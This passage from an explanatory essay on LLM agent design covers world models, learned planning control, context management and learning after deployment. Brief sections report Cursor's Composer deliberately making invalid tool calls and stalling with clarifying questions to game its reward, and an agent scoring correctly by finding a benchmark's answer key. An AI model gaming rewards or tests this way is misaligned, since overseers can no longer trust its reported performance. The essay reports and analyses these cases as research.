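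Qian and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is more scaffolding, with separate modules to decide when to simulate, compare results with expectations and keep track of the task. The other is training that rewards models for calling the simulator when it is useful and for sending it varied queries. None of the nine models they tested had been trained to use a world model this way, and they excluded Claude and Gemini models because of cost.

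### Planning learned by one model

According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, rather than relying on prompts and workflows. In Deng and colleagues' self-regulating model, described earlier, for example, a single LLM acts as both policy and world model.

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model to write a forecast before each action, using the usual methods of imitating examples and then practising with rewards. The model learned to write forecasts that looked right but had little connection to what happened next, and sometimes misled it. They call this the format-capability gap and attribute it to the late stages of training, which they think draw out a model's existing abilities well but are poor at adding new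 ones.

Their solution has three stages:

1. Before the usual fine-tuning, they take a large number of recorded agent runs and insert, at various points, a summary of what happened later in the run and an estimate of the chance of success. The model learns to write these passages from the earlier part of the run alone.
2. They fine-tune the model on selected examples that present the forecast in a fixed format, followed by an action.
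3. They use reinforcement learning to reward successful tasks and accurate forecasts. The model lists the milestones it expects and earns a reward if they actually occur.

The third stage also scores the model's confidence q, its stated probability of success, with the rule

R = I − (q − I)²,

where I is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A model that forecasts 80% and succeeds gets 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. If it fails, it gets −0.64, while a more modest forecast of 30% would have cost it only 0.09. This matters because the training also rewards steps in which the model is confident. Without the penalty, the model could collect that reward by always predicting success.

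The method beat other ways of training the same model on search and mathematics tasks. The model had only about 2 billion parameters. An LLM generated the success estimates in the first stage, because measuring them by running each task dozens of times would have taken too much compute.

SiRA, which plans through a scaffold, needs no training, and its designers can replace the world model without changing anything else. But it is slow because each step takes many LLM calls, and Zhang and colleagues add that a separate simulator may not match the policy it serves. The trained model predicts outcomes and chooses an action in one pass. However, no code compares its options, so it can write a good forecast and then take an action that doesn't follow from it. Both approaches depend on the quality of the predictions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, that quality came from how they trained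 the model, not from where the prediction took place.

### World models in "reactive" agents

On their project page, Deng and colleagues describe prompted workflows, trained policies and even reasoning LLMs as choosing their next action "reactively", which suggests that these systems respond to the situation without any model of what will follow. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that this can't be true of a sufficiently capable general agent, because, as mentioned earlier, any such agent has a world model encoded in its policy.

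They consider an environment with finitely many states, where the agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and faces rules that don't change. P is the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ with

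| P̂ − P | ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent. If it does so for goals of up to 11 subgoals, the estimate is within 0.2 of the true probability. If it does so for goals of up to 101 subgoals, the estimate is within about 0.06.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, an observer could ask it to make an action produce a certain result either at most 70 times in 100 attempts or more than 70 times, and to indicate its choice with its first move. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal. The observer then raises and lowers the threshold to find where the agent switches goals. That threshold, as a fraction of the 100 attempts, is close to the true probability that the action produces the result. The method resembles working out someone's private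 odds by offering them a series of bets.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version on agents in a random environment of 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The observer could still recover the environment's rules with low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at single-step goals while its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. An agent can therefore be reactive in this sense, but it would be no use for an overnight repair.

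"Reactive" can describe how a system chooses its actions, but a system that handles a wide range of long tasks must still have information about the consequences of those actions. Xing, Deng and Hou can't assume that an LLM agent lacks a world model just because none of its components is called one.

The result is only limited evidence that LLM agents decide by predicting consequences, though. Richens and colleagues stress that it proves a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. If someone computed the best action for every situation and goal in advance and stored the answers in a table, an observer could recover the environment's rules from the table, but looking up an entry would involve no prediction. Qian and colleagues' agents also show that an agent can have a prediction without using it.

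The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which a coding agent never does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. Richens and colleagues conclude that if a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, engineers have less reason to avoid building one explicitly, and that an explicit model is easier to inspect and to plan with. This is consistent with the position of Xing, Deng and Hou.

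### Is a separately trained world model internal?

*Critique of Agent Model* treats GIC's separately trained world model as internal, although, as noted earlier, it does not differ in location or origin from the evaluator in the overnight agent's scaffold. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, call separate world models external and count look-ahead as internalised only when it is part of the policy itself.

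*PAN* (2025), which presents a world model built by the group, gives the reason for the separation. A world model improves by reducing its prediction error, while an agent model improves through rewards for reaching goals. Mixing them could be harmful, since an agent rewarded for success might come to predict the outcomes it is rewarded for. This is a good reason to train two modules, but it doesn't explain why both belong to the agent. *PAN* defines the agent model as a learned version of the agent and the world model as a learned approximation of its environment. This definition doesn't make the world model external either, because a person's memory of her street is also about her environment and is still hers.

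Xing, Deng and Hou could say that a module is internal when the agent's choices depend on its predictions. That definition would include GIC's world model, but also the prompted one in SiRA and the simulator that Qian and colleagues provided as a tool. It would even include the copy of the customer data that the overnight agent used to test its command. The copy did the job of a world model, probably more accurately than a learned one would have, but most people would call it test equipment.

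A better way to distinguish GIC from SiRA is by what controls the use of the world model. SiRA simulates at every step because its code requires it, whereas GIC's learned configurator would decide when to consult the world model and how far ahead to look. The trouble that Qian and colleagues' agents had with their simulator suggests that this difference matters, but it no longer separates GIC from scaffolded agents in general. Without being told to, the overnight agent's model decided to try its blocked command on a copy of the data, and the scaffold ran the test.

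Xing, Deng and Hou could add that GIC's parts would develop together, with the agent learning from experience simulated by its world model. A tool that engineers attach to a finished model has not developed with it, but some scaffolds are beginning to do so. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* describes efforts to update a model and its harness jointly, using what happens after deployment. If learning together is what makes GIC's world model internal, a harness that develops this way would be internal too.

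## Self-regulation of when and how much to plan

Predicting consequences takes time and tokens, and many steps don't need it. The overnight agent had good reason to predict consequences before touching the customer database, but very little reason to do so before listing the files in a folder. Software outside the model can set how much planning each step gets, or the model can learn to set this itself. In GIC, the configurator sets the amount of planning.

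Suppose a repair takes 20 steps and 5 of them need planning. A plan takes 1,000 tokens, an action 100, and a decision about whether to plan 50. An agent that always plans uses 20 × (1,000 + 100) = 22,000 tokens. One that plans selectively uses 20 × (50 + 100) + 5 × 1,000 = 8,000. Selective planning uses fewer tokens until the agent plans at 19 of the 20 steps, when the totals are equal. This assumes that the agent picks the right five steps. If it skips one plan it needed and then uses more than 15,000 tokens undoing the mistake, it would have used fewer tokens by planning every time.

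### Caps, settings and learned choices

The developer's caps on turns and spending are the crudest kind of regulation. A token budget ends a run at the same point whether the agent is one edit away from the fix or making no progress. A fixed review stage gives a reworded comment as much scrutiny as a change to the password check. But these rules always apply, so the developer knows the worst case in advance.

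Reasoning models offer finer control. Deng and colleagues describe several kinds of control in their paper on self-regulated planning. OpenAI's o1 and o3 let the user choose low, medium or high effort, but the model can't adjust that setting from one step to the next. Some developers penalise long reasoning during training, which shortens it on average. Others train a model to choose between reasoning at length and answering at once. One such model, A²FM, makes this choice only at the start of a task, so the choice can't reflect how the task is going.

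Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, let models choose at each step whether to plan by telling them to do so "only when necessary", but the models often ended up planning every time or never. They also had Llama 3.3 70B plan on fixed schedules in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a search through a partly hidden network. In both, planning every few steps worked better than planning at every step or not at all. In the network search, the agent that always planned doubled back the most, so too much planning made its behaviour worse and used more compute.

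Paglieri and colleagues express the trade-off as a rule. The agent should make a new plan when

E[ V(c_t, p_t) − V(c_t, p_{t−1}) ] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

Here c_t is what the agent knows at time t, p_t is the new plan, p_{t−1} is the plan it already has, and V is the reward it can expect from there. The terms on the right are the downsides of planning, namely the tokens used, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. Training penalizes the agent for the tokens in each plan and rewards it for success, so it learns to roughly follow the rule without ever calculating any of these terms.

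The training needed two stages to work. An 8-billion-parameter model first imitated 1,024 recorded games that mixed planned and unplanned steps, then practised with reinforcement learning. It slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion-parameter model (0.387 to 0.379) while using 85% fewer tokens. Without the imitation stage, a model that was free to plan did worse than one that never planned.

### LeCun's proposal of 2022

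The word "configurator" appears in an earlier design by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with one world model that can be set up differently for each task. The configurator adjusts the modules for perception, prediction, cost and action to suit the task, so that a driving agent, for instance, attends to the road rather than the leaves beside it.

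LeCun's agent could act in two modes. In Mode 1 it reacted directly to what it perceived. In Mode 2 it proposed a sequence of actions, predicted the results, and revised the sequence to lower its expected cost. Because it had only one world model, it could plan only one complex task at a time. He therefore suggested training the reactive policy to reproduce the actions that planning had found, so that a practised skill would no longer need planning.

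The configurator could change how much weight the agent gave to each of its basic drives, but not the drives themselves, which LeCun wanted fixed to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed how to build and train the configurator among the parts still to be defined.

### Three stages in one decision

Deng and colleagues built a narrower version. Their model, SR²AM, has a configurator that doesn't retune other modules. At each turn it decides whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act without planning. They write the probability that the agent takes action a_t as

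p(a_t | ŝ_t) = Σ_{u_t, c_t} p_α(a_t | ŝ_t, c_t) × p_{π_f}(c_t | ŝ_t, u_t) × p_κ(u_t | ŝ_t).

The rightmost term is the configurator κ, which uses the agent's estimate of the situation, ŝ_t, to make a decision u_t about planning. The planner π_f then produces a plan c_t, which lists proposed actions and the states they should lead to, as in the simulative reasoning described earlier. Finally, the actor α chooses an action based on the plan. Suppose the configurator decides to plan 80% of the time in some situation, and the agent reproduces the bug first in 90% of the cases where it plans and 40% of those where it doesn't. The overall chance that it reproduces the bug first is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

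All three are stretches of text that a single LLM writes before it acts. To teach the model to write them, Deng and colleagues built training examples in two ways:

- **Version 0.1** has 8 billion parameters and is the model described earlier, which learned from 4,845 records of a prompted scaffold. The scaffold ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and worked through 6,400 questions. The researchers kept only successful runs that used more than three modules or actions.
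- **Version 1.0** has 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved problems in its usual free-form way, and an annotator, also DeepSeek-V3.2, then read each complete record. It marked the steps where a plan was needed and wrote the plan that would have fitted, without giving away later results. This produced 10,787 examples from 12,800 questions.

The researchers changed methods because a 32-billion-parameter model trained the first way was only modestly better than the 8-billion one.

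The next stage of training was reinforcement learning. An attempt received a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required structure, 0.8 for a correct answer without it, and 0.2 for a wrong answer with it. The model tried each question several times, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than the group's average. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation. If half the attempts receive 1 and half receive 0.2, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the attempts score +1 and −1 respectively. Unlike Paglieri and colleagues' reward, this one doesn't penalize planning.

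### Accuracy and tokens

Deng and colleagues tested SR²AM on 11 benchmarks with a search engine, a web browser and a tool for running Python code. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 57.0%. The table compares the larger version with MiroThinker, another trained agent of its size, and with DeepSeek-V3.2, its teacher model, all using the same tools.

| | SR²AM (30B) | MiroThinker-v1.5 (30B) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) |
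|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 benchmarks) | 95.5% | 98.1% | 94.9% |
| Science (3) | 60.2% | 61.6% | 67.3% |
| Data in tables (2) | 69.5% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Web research (3) | 59.5% | 66.5% | 59.3% |
| All 11 | 71.3% | 74.2% | 73.2% |
| Reasoning tokens per problem | 5,518 | 11,295 | 3,012 |

SR²AM nearly matches a teacher model more than 20 times its size. It does worst against MiroThinker on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, where it scored 22.5% to MiroThinker's 38.6%.

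SR²AM's main efficiency claim is that it uses 25.8% to 95.3% fewer reasoning tokens than competitive agents of similar size. The 95.3% figure comes from a comparison with ASearcher, which used unusually many tokens, averaging about 117,000 per problem. The saving against MiroThinker is 51%. These models differ in their training data and starting points, so the comparison can't isolate the configurator's contribution. The teacher also used fewer tokens than SR²AM, though each of its tokens takes more computation to produce. Before any of this training, SR²AM's base model used about as many tokens with the same tools (5,410) but scored only 53.1%, so the training improved accuracy rather than reducing token use.

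In a more controlled test, Deng and colleagues gave the smaller version and its base model, Qwen3-8B, the same 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The base model's accuracy peaked halfway and then fell, while its reasoning kept getting longer. SR²AM finished with 34.1% fewer tokens and a higher pass rate, 56.2% compared with 47.6%, but it had already been trained on the 4,845 examples. When the researchers instead trained the base model on examples of ordinary reasoning built around o4-mini's actions, the structured examples still gave better results, by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points.

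### Which parts helped

Deng and colleagues removed the components of version 1.0 from the training examples one at a time to see what each contributed. They tested each resulting model on 330 questions, three times each.

| Training examples | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4,925 | 66.6% |
| Without free-form reasoning | 1,188 | 46.8% |
| Without predicted states in the plans | 4,602 | 65.2% |
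| Without the option to skip planning | 5,451 | 65.2% |
| Without the limit on how far web plans look ahead | 4,829 | 65.3% |
| Teacher's original reasoning only | 3,844 | 65.3% |
| Complete, then reinforcement learning | 5,414 | 72.8% |

Free-form reasoning, the part that SR²AM shares with ordinary reasoning models, matters most by far. Removing any other part lowers the score by less than 1.5 points, which could easily be chance with this many questions. Training on the teacher's plain reasoning gave nearly the same accuracy with 22% fewer tokens. Reinforcement learning added 6.2 points, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained on plain reasoning and then given the same reinforcement learning.

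The option to skip planning saved only about 10% of the tokens, compared with 64% in the invented example, because SR²AM seldom skips. It planned on 84% of turns before reinforcement learning and 86% after. At that rate, it would plan at about 17 of the example's 20 steps and use 20,000 tokens instead of 22,000. The reward did not penalize planning, so the model had little incentive to plan less.

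Reinforcement learning made the model plan further ahead, increasing its average horizon by 22.8%. The increase was largest in science (32.7%) and smallest in web research (20.9%), where results are harder to foresee and the training examples contained short plans. The share of turns with a plan of two or more steps rose from 5.3% to 14.9%, but most plans still covered a single step.

In two of the published runs, the model had to find how many non-native crocodiles people had found in Florida between 2000 and 2020. Before reinforcement learning, it added up the records and answered 7. Afterwards, it planned an extra check and answered 6, which the benchmark counts as correct. Deng and colleagues present this as checking against an authoritative source, but the source was a web page containing the benchmark's own answers. Although the model planned the check itself, its answer improved because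 it found the answer key.

The other question asked for the French equivalent of a Gaulish name. The earlier model found the answer in its first search, confirmed it and got it right in all three attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model found the same answer, spent more than 60 messages trying to confirm it, and was then marked wrong for leaving out the hyphens. It failed all three attempts. Deng and colleagues conclude that the configurator still needs to learn when to stop. They have not yet compared its decisions with those that would have been best in hindsight, so nobody knows how often it plans at the right moments. Some of the regulation came from ordinary caps, which stopped any test run at 100 turns or 60 minutes.

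### Models that manage their own context

SR²AM also keeps its whole history in context, which its designers list as a limitation. Deciding what to forget is another kind of self-regulation. *MEMENTO* (2026) distinguishes systems that prompt a model to manage its memory, systems that give the job to a separate component, and systems that train the model to do it. The scaffold triggered the overnight agent's compaction when the context was nearly full, whether or not the model had finished with the details.

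Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, trained models called StateLMs to do this for themselves. A StateLM searches a long document, reads a passage, writes what matters in a notebook and deletes the passage from its context, leaving a short marker. In an ordinary agent loop, each action a_t and observation o_t stays in the history s_t for good:

s_{t+1} = s_t ∥ (a_t, o_t),

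where ∥ means "followed by". In a StateLM the history becomes s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, o_t), where F can also remove things, at the model's request. The amount of text in context rises and falls as the model works.

The training resembled SR²AM's. Claude Opus 4.1 worked through about 3,300 examples with a prompt that gave guidelines for managing context. The researchers discarded runs that gave wrong answers or failed to delete text in time, trained smaller models on the rest, and refined some of these with reinforcement learning. On 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the 14-billion-parameter StateLM scored about 52%, while the ordinary model it started from scored about 5% with a search tool. When the models had to find one sentence in two million tokens without a search tool, the StateLM succeeded 84% of the time and the ordinary model 2%. Much of that gap arose because the ordinary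 model processed only the first 128,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues also gave the same tools and detailed instructions to models without the training. On questions about long documents, the 14-billion-parameter model answered at most 30% correctly, often because its context overflowed. But a 235-billion-parameter model without the training scored 55% on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly above the best trained StateLM. A sufficiently strong model can therefore manage its context with only a prompt, while a small one needs training.

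Other work supports the same conclusion. *Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to insert and delete text in its own context. The model matched the accuracy of models 16 times larger and cut the average context length by 51%. *Continuous Context Management* (2026) had agents rewrite a compact memory at every step. After training, they outperformed an agent that kept its full history but had no such training.

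*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) found that a model's activations just before an action encode whether it needs to compress its history or recall something, and that context length doesn't explain these signals. The paper then uses the signals to guide compression and to fetch old evidence from an external store, so its method relies on both the model's internal state and external scaffolding.

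### Agency or only efficiency?

The first version of SR²AM is unusually good evidence on this question because the same routine existed first outside a model and then inside one. The original configurator followed a prompt, written by a person, to analyse the user's intent, make a plan, reflect on the plan and revise it if necessary, then act and summarise the result. The trained model learned this order. In a published run, it starts a web search task by planning, reflecting and planning again before it takes any action.

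Copying the routine clearly improved efficiency, since one small model replaced a set of separately prompted ones. It is unclear whether it also improved performance, because the results don't include a score for the original scaffold.

In Foster's view, the copying created no agency. He divides an agent into a goal, a policy, a memory and an environment, and training moved only part of the policy from the scaffold into the weights. The goal still came from the user, and the scaffold still kept the history and ran the tools.

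Deng and colleagues suggest that ordinary reasoning models lack "genuine internal agency" over their own planning, and that a learned configurator is a step towards it. Their best support comes from reinforcement learning. The training examples had limited plans for uncertain web tasks to two steps, but during reinforcement learning the model began to make longer plans in all four kinds of task, without any rule or reward for doing so. This part of its self-regulation is therefore more plausibly its own than the sequence it copied from a prompt. The same is true of its habit of checking too much, which it also developed during reinforcement learning.

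Copying the routine into the weights may have been a step backwards for control. A routine in a prompt is text, and an agent with permission to edit that text could drop the reflection stage after finding it useless. The large untrained model in Liu and colleagues' experiment followed written instructions of this kind and managed its context about as well as the trained one. Once the routine is in the weights, only more training can change it, so a model that wastes 60 messages confirming an answer one day will be just as inclined to do so the next. Deng and colleagues hope that a configurator will eventually govern when an agent updates its world model, revises its identity or reconsiders its goals.

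## Learning after deployment

An agent that could train itself might correct a habit such as checking too much. In the passage that Downes quotes, Xing, Deng and Hou favour a notion of agency that "treats learning as continuous and endogenous", meaning that learning never stops and comes from within the system. Their agent updates its weights from what happens in deployment and also trains on hypothetical events that its world model generates.

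The overnight agent only kept notes, and its weights didn't change. Whether that is a reason to doubt its agency depends partly on what changing the weights can achieve that keeping notes can't.

### Real and simulated experience

Learning from real interaction is a loop with four steps:

1. The agent works on a real task and keeps a record of what it saw, what it did and what happened.
2. A reward scores the outcome, using evidence such as test results or the user's reaction.
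3. A training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which led to high scores become more likely in similar situations.
4. The updated model goes back to work, and its changed behaviour produces the next round of experience.

Learning from simulated experience replaces the first step. The agent proposes an action, the world model predicts the next state, and this repeats until the imagined episode ends. The reward and the training then work as before. Unlike simulative reasoning, this changes the weights. The Embedded Vision Summit abstract describes a GIC agent training this way offline, by reinforcement learning.

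Other groups already train agents this way. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes WebEvolver, which trains a world model to predict the next web page and uses simulated browsing to improve the agent. The survey also warns that a world model can produce plausible but false results, which the agent then learns to exploit. For example, if a world model wrongly predicts that restarting the server permanently fixes the logouts, an agent that practises in it will learn to rely on restarts.

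*PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully six models, including a new world model from Xing and Deng's group, could simulate plans as video. That model, also called PAN 2, did best. It simulated 75.1% of individual steps correctly, but it got every step right in only 34.0% of plans. An agent learning from its simulations would therefore have learned something false from about two thirds of the plans. The step and plan figures together suggest that 90% accuracy per step would make about two thirds of plans fully correct.

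PAN 2 also let an agent learn by trial and error. The agent had to get a ball out of a tube whose red cap was glued on, a fact recorded only in the world model's text. It pulled the red cap, twisted it, wrongly concluded from the video that the cap had come off, and removed the blue cap on its sixth attempt. The agent was an ordinary LLM, Kimi-K3, with its earlier attempts in its context. Chen and colleagues describe training agents on such experience as a next step, so what the agent learned in this demonstration lasted for one episode and did not change its weights.

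### Learning with fixed weights

A system can also learn by changing what its model reads. It can save notes, or store whole episodes and retrieve the ones that resemble the current task. It can also save successful procedures as skills, such as a script that reproduces a login bug, or rewrite its own standing prompt after a failure. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes an agent that briefly explores a new environment, turns what it saw into rules of cause and effect, and adds them to the prompt for all later tasks. In another system, Evo-Memory, the agent can choose to prune and reorganise old memories as one of its actions.

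In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured what such a memory adds. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the system they tested. Their agent served simulated bank customers and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times, and after each attempt it wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that".

With memory, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory when the only feedback was whether it had succeeded. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as without memory and solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with the same corrections. Because the tasks repeated, these gains are better evidence that the agents remembered lessons than that they could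 apply them to something new.

The rules one model wrote also helped another. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points when it read Sonnet's rules, and Sonnet's rose by 6.6 points when it read Mistral's. Engineers can't copy a change in one model's weights into an unrelated model in this way.

### WorldEvolver

GIC's world model would presumably improve through training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, built a world model that improves during deployment while all its parameters, and the agent's, stay frozen. Their system, WorldEvolver, repeats five steps:

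1. The agent drafts an action.
2. The scaffold retrieves the five most similar past actions and what each one led to. The world model, a prompted LLM, uses them to predict the result of the draft.
3. The scaffold shows the agent this prediction only if the world model was confident enough, and the agent then chooses its final action.
4. The agent acts, and the scaffold stores the action and its real result.
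5. If the prediction for that action was wrong, another LLM call writes a rule to prevent the mistake. Each rule has a score that goes up or down as later events support or contradict it, and rules that fall to zero drop out of the prompt.

Similarity here is the number of words two actions share, divided by the number of different words in both. "Open fridge 1" and "open cabinet 1" share two of four words, so they score 0.5. The measure of confidence is

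q = exp( (1/n) Σ log p(y_i) ),

where p(y_i) is the probability that the world model gave to the i-th of the n tokens in its prediction. For a prediction of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, q is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

The tests used two text games, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). With the model Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the share of results that WorldEvolver predicted word for word rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld. Stored episodes accounted for most of the improvement; with the rules alone, the ALFWorld figure was 7.5%. Some of the improvement probably came from learning how the games phrase things, since a score for similarity in meaning rose much less in ALFWorld, from 68 to 80 out of 100.

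Better predictions had a smaller effect on how many tasks the agents solved. The table shows the share of tasks that two kinds of prompted agent, ReAct and ReflAct, solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Game and agent | Gemma alone | Gemma with WorldEvolver | GPT-5.4-mini alone | GPT-5.4-mini with WorldEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ReAct | 24% | 26% | 49% | 51% |
| ALFWorld, ReflAct | 26% | 28% | 50% | 47% |
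| ScienceWorld, ReAct | 44% | 52% | 66% | 63% |
| ScienceWorld, ReflAct | 42% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The weaker model improved in all four settings, though in ALFWorld by only two or three tasks out of 134. The stronger model improved in two and got worse in two, and all four of its differences could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think the stronger model could already infer most results without help.

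WorldEvolver also tested whether lessons carried over from one task to the next. Clearing the memory before each recorded run cut exact predictions in ScienceWorld from 51.6% to 20.7%. But clearing it before each new task lowered the agents' success rate by only 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. The agents still kept their memory across the five attempts at each task, and they could often recover from a wrong prediction once they saw what happened. WorldEvolver is therefore good evidence that a frozen system can learn how its environment behaves, but weak evidence that this knowledge helps with the next task.

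### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model more control over its own changes by having it write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes out its implications, and a training program updates the model's weights on those sentences. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If the update helped, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write that kind of material again.

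The 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. Training on its own notes raised this to 39.7%. After it learned to write better notes, it reached 47.0%, slightly more than with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. So the form of the training text matters as well as its content. But the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones, and testing each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds because it required a separate round of training.

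The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own scaffold but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent. In each round, the system picks a version of the agent from an archive, an LLM studies that version's failures and suggests an improvement, and the agent edits its own code to make the change. The system then tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. The agent had added better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that tries several fixes and chooses among them. These improvements also helped when the researchers switched to other models.

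The self-adapting model changes its own weights, while the Darwin Gödel Machine changes the code around its model. On the control reading of "internalised", the second system has at least as good a claim to agency, because it can rewrite the structure that Xing, Deng and Hou regard as external. Neither system has full control, because researchers wrote the first system's procedure for training on its notes and the second system's procedure for choosing and testing versions.

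### How far deployed models change their weights

Most deployed models don't update their weights as they are used. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarises the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up a separate database. The article compares Claude to the protagonist of *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

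The coding tool Cursor is an important exception. By March 2026 it was updating its Composer model from users' behaviour as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. An earlier model for suggesting code, which Cursor updated every 1.5 to 2 hours, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

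Composer also developed some bad habits while learning from real users. The company at first discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, so it learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both habits and changed the reward.

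Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that routine weight updates will spread first in high-volume work with clear feedback, which describes Cursor's situation well. A bug like the logouts, which one developer encounters once, provides very little data for this kind of training.

### Keeping old lessons while learning new ones

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of learning, using the same 8-billion-parameter model in most of its tests. A learner goes through K stages, and R_{i,j} is its score on task j after stage i, with stage 0 meaning before any learning. Two averages then measure how the stages affect each other:

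Backward transfer = (1/(K−1)) Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k})

Forward transfer = (1/(K−1)) Σ_{k=2}^{K} (R_{k−1,k} − R_{0,k})

If an agent scores 70% on login bugs just after learning about them but 55% after also learning about billing, its backward transfer is −15 points, which means it has forgotten some of what it learned about login bugs. If learning about login bugs alone raised its billing score from 40% to 46%, its forward transfer is +6 points.

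A system that stores what it learns as text can still forget it, depending on how it edits the text. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt, improved quickly on financial questions but lost almost all of the gain when it moved on to biology. SDFT, which trains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, learned three unrelated tasks in turn and ended at or above its starting score on all of them.

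The results were different when the methods had to learn monthly revisions to Wikipedia without damaging facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 (where 1 is perfect). SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, because it kept previous facts and corrupted others in the process. A form of reinforcement learning did better at updating facts without this damage, but it did badly when the feedback was noisy, as in predicting share prices from company reports. On that task, only SDFT improved on future years, reaching about 62% accuracy. No method was best at everything, and these results come from a small model that didn't reason before answering.

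Rehearsal, which repeats earlier material during training, can reduce forgetting in the weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) wrote 3,000 facts into a model in stages. After five later updates, retention of the first stage was 19.3% without rehearsal and 84.8% with it. Even with rehearsal, the model recalled only 31.0% of the 3,000 facts, compared with 61.2% when it learned them all at once, and its score on a test of common sense fell by 13.7 points. Rehearsal also requires keeping the old material, so a system that learns in its weights may still need a file on disk.

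Weight updates can generalise well within one kind of task. *SE-JEPA* (2026) updated a visual world model with experience from handling rope, which cut the average final error by 47% on 91 rope problems it had not learned from. Transfer between different kinds of task remains harder for both approaches.

Stored memory has a different weakness. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) explains that as a store grows, outdated and low-quality entries begin to dominate what the system retrieves, and concludes that a memory needs a way to forget on purpose. Deleting a bad entry is easy once someone finds it, whereas undoing a bad weight update usually means restoring an earlier version of the model and losing whatever else it has learned since. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems, therefore recommends version control and regression tests (checks that old skills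 still work) for any learning that changes a model's parameters.

Notes and weight updates also use resources at different times. A note takes little effort to write, but the model has to read it again whenever it is relevant. If the scaffold loads a 50-token note in 10,000 calls, the model reads 500,000 extra tokens. A weight update takes a lot of work to make and test, but afterwards it adds nothing to the prompt.

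### The lesson about server time

A developer may want next month's agent to know what this one discovered overnight. If she keeps the agent's note, the scaffold can load it the next night and the model can use it immediately. She can also read the note, see which session wrote it and correct it if the company later switches to a different clock. But the scaffold may not load the note when it is needed. For example, a bug report about customers losing their shopping baskets could have the same cause but never mention logins.

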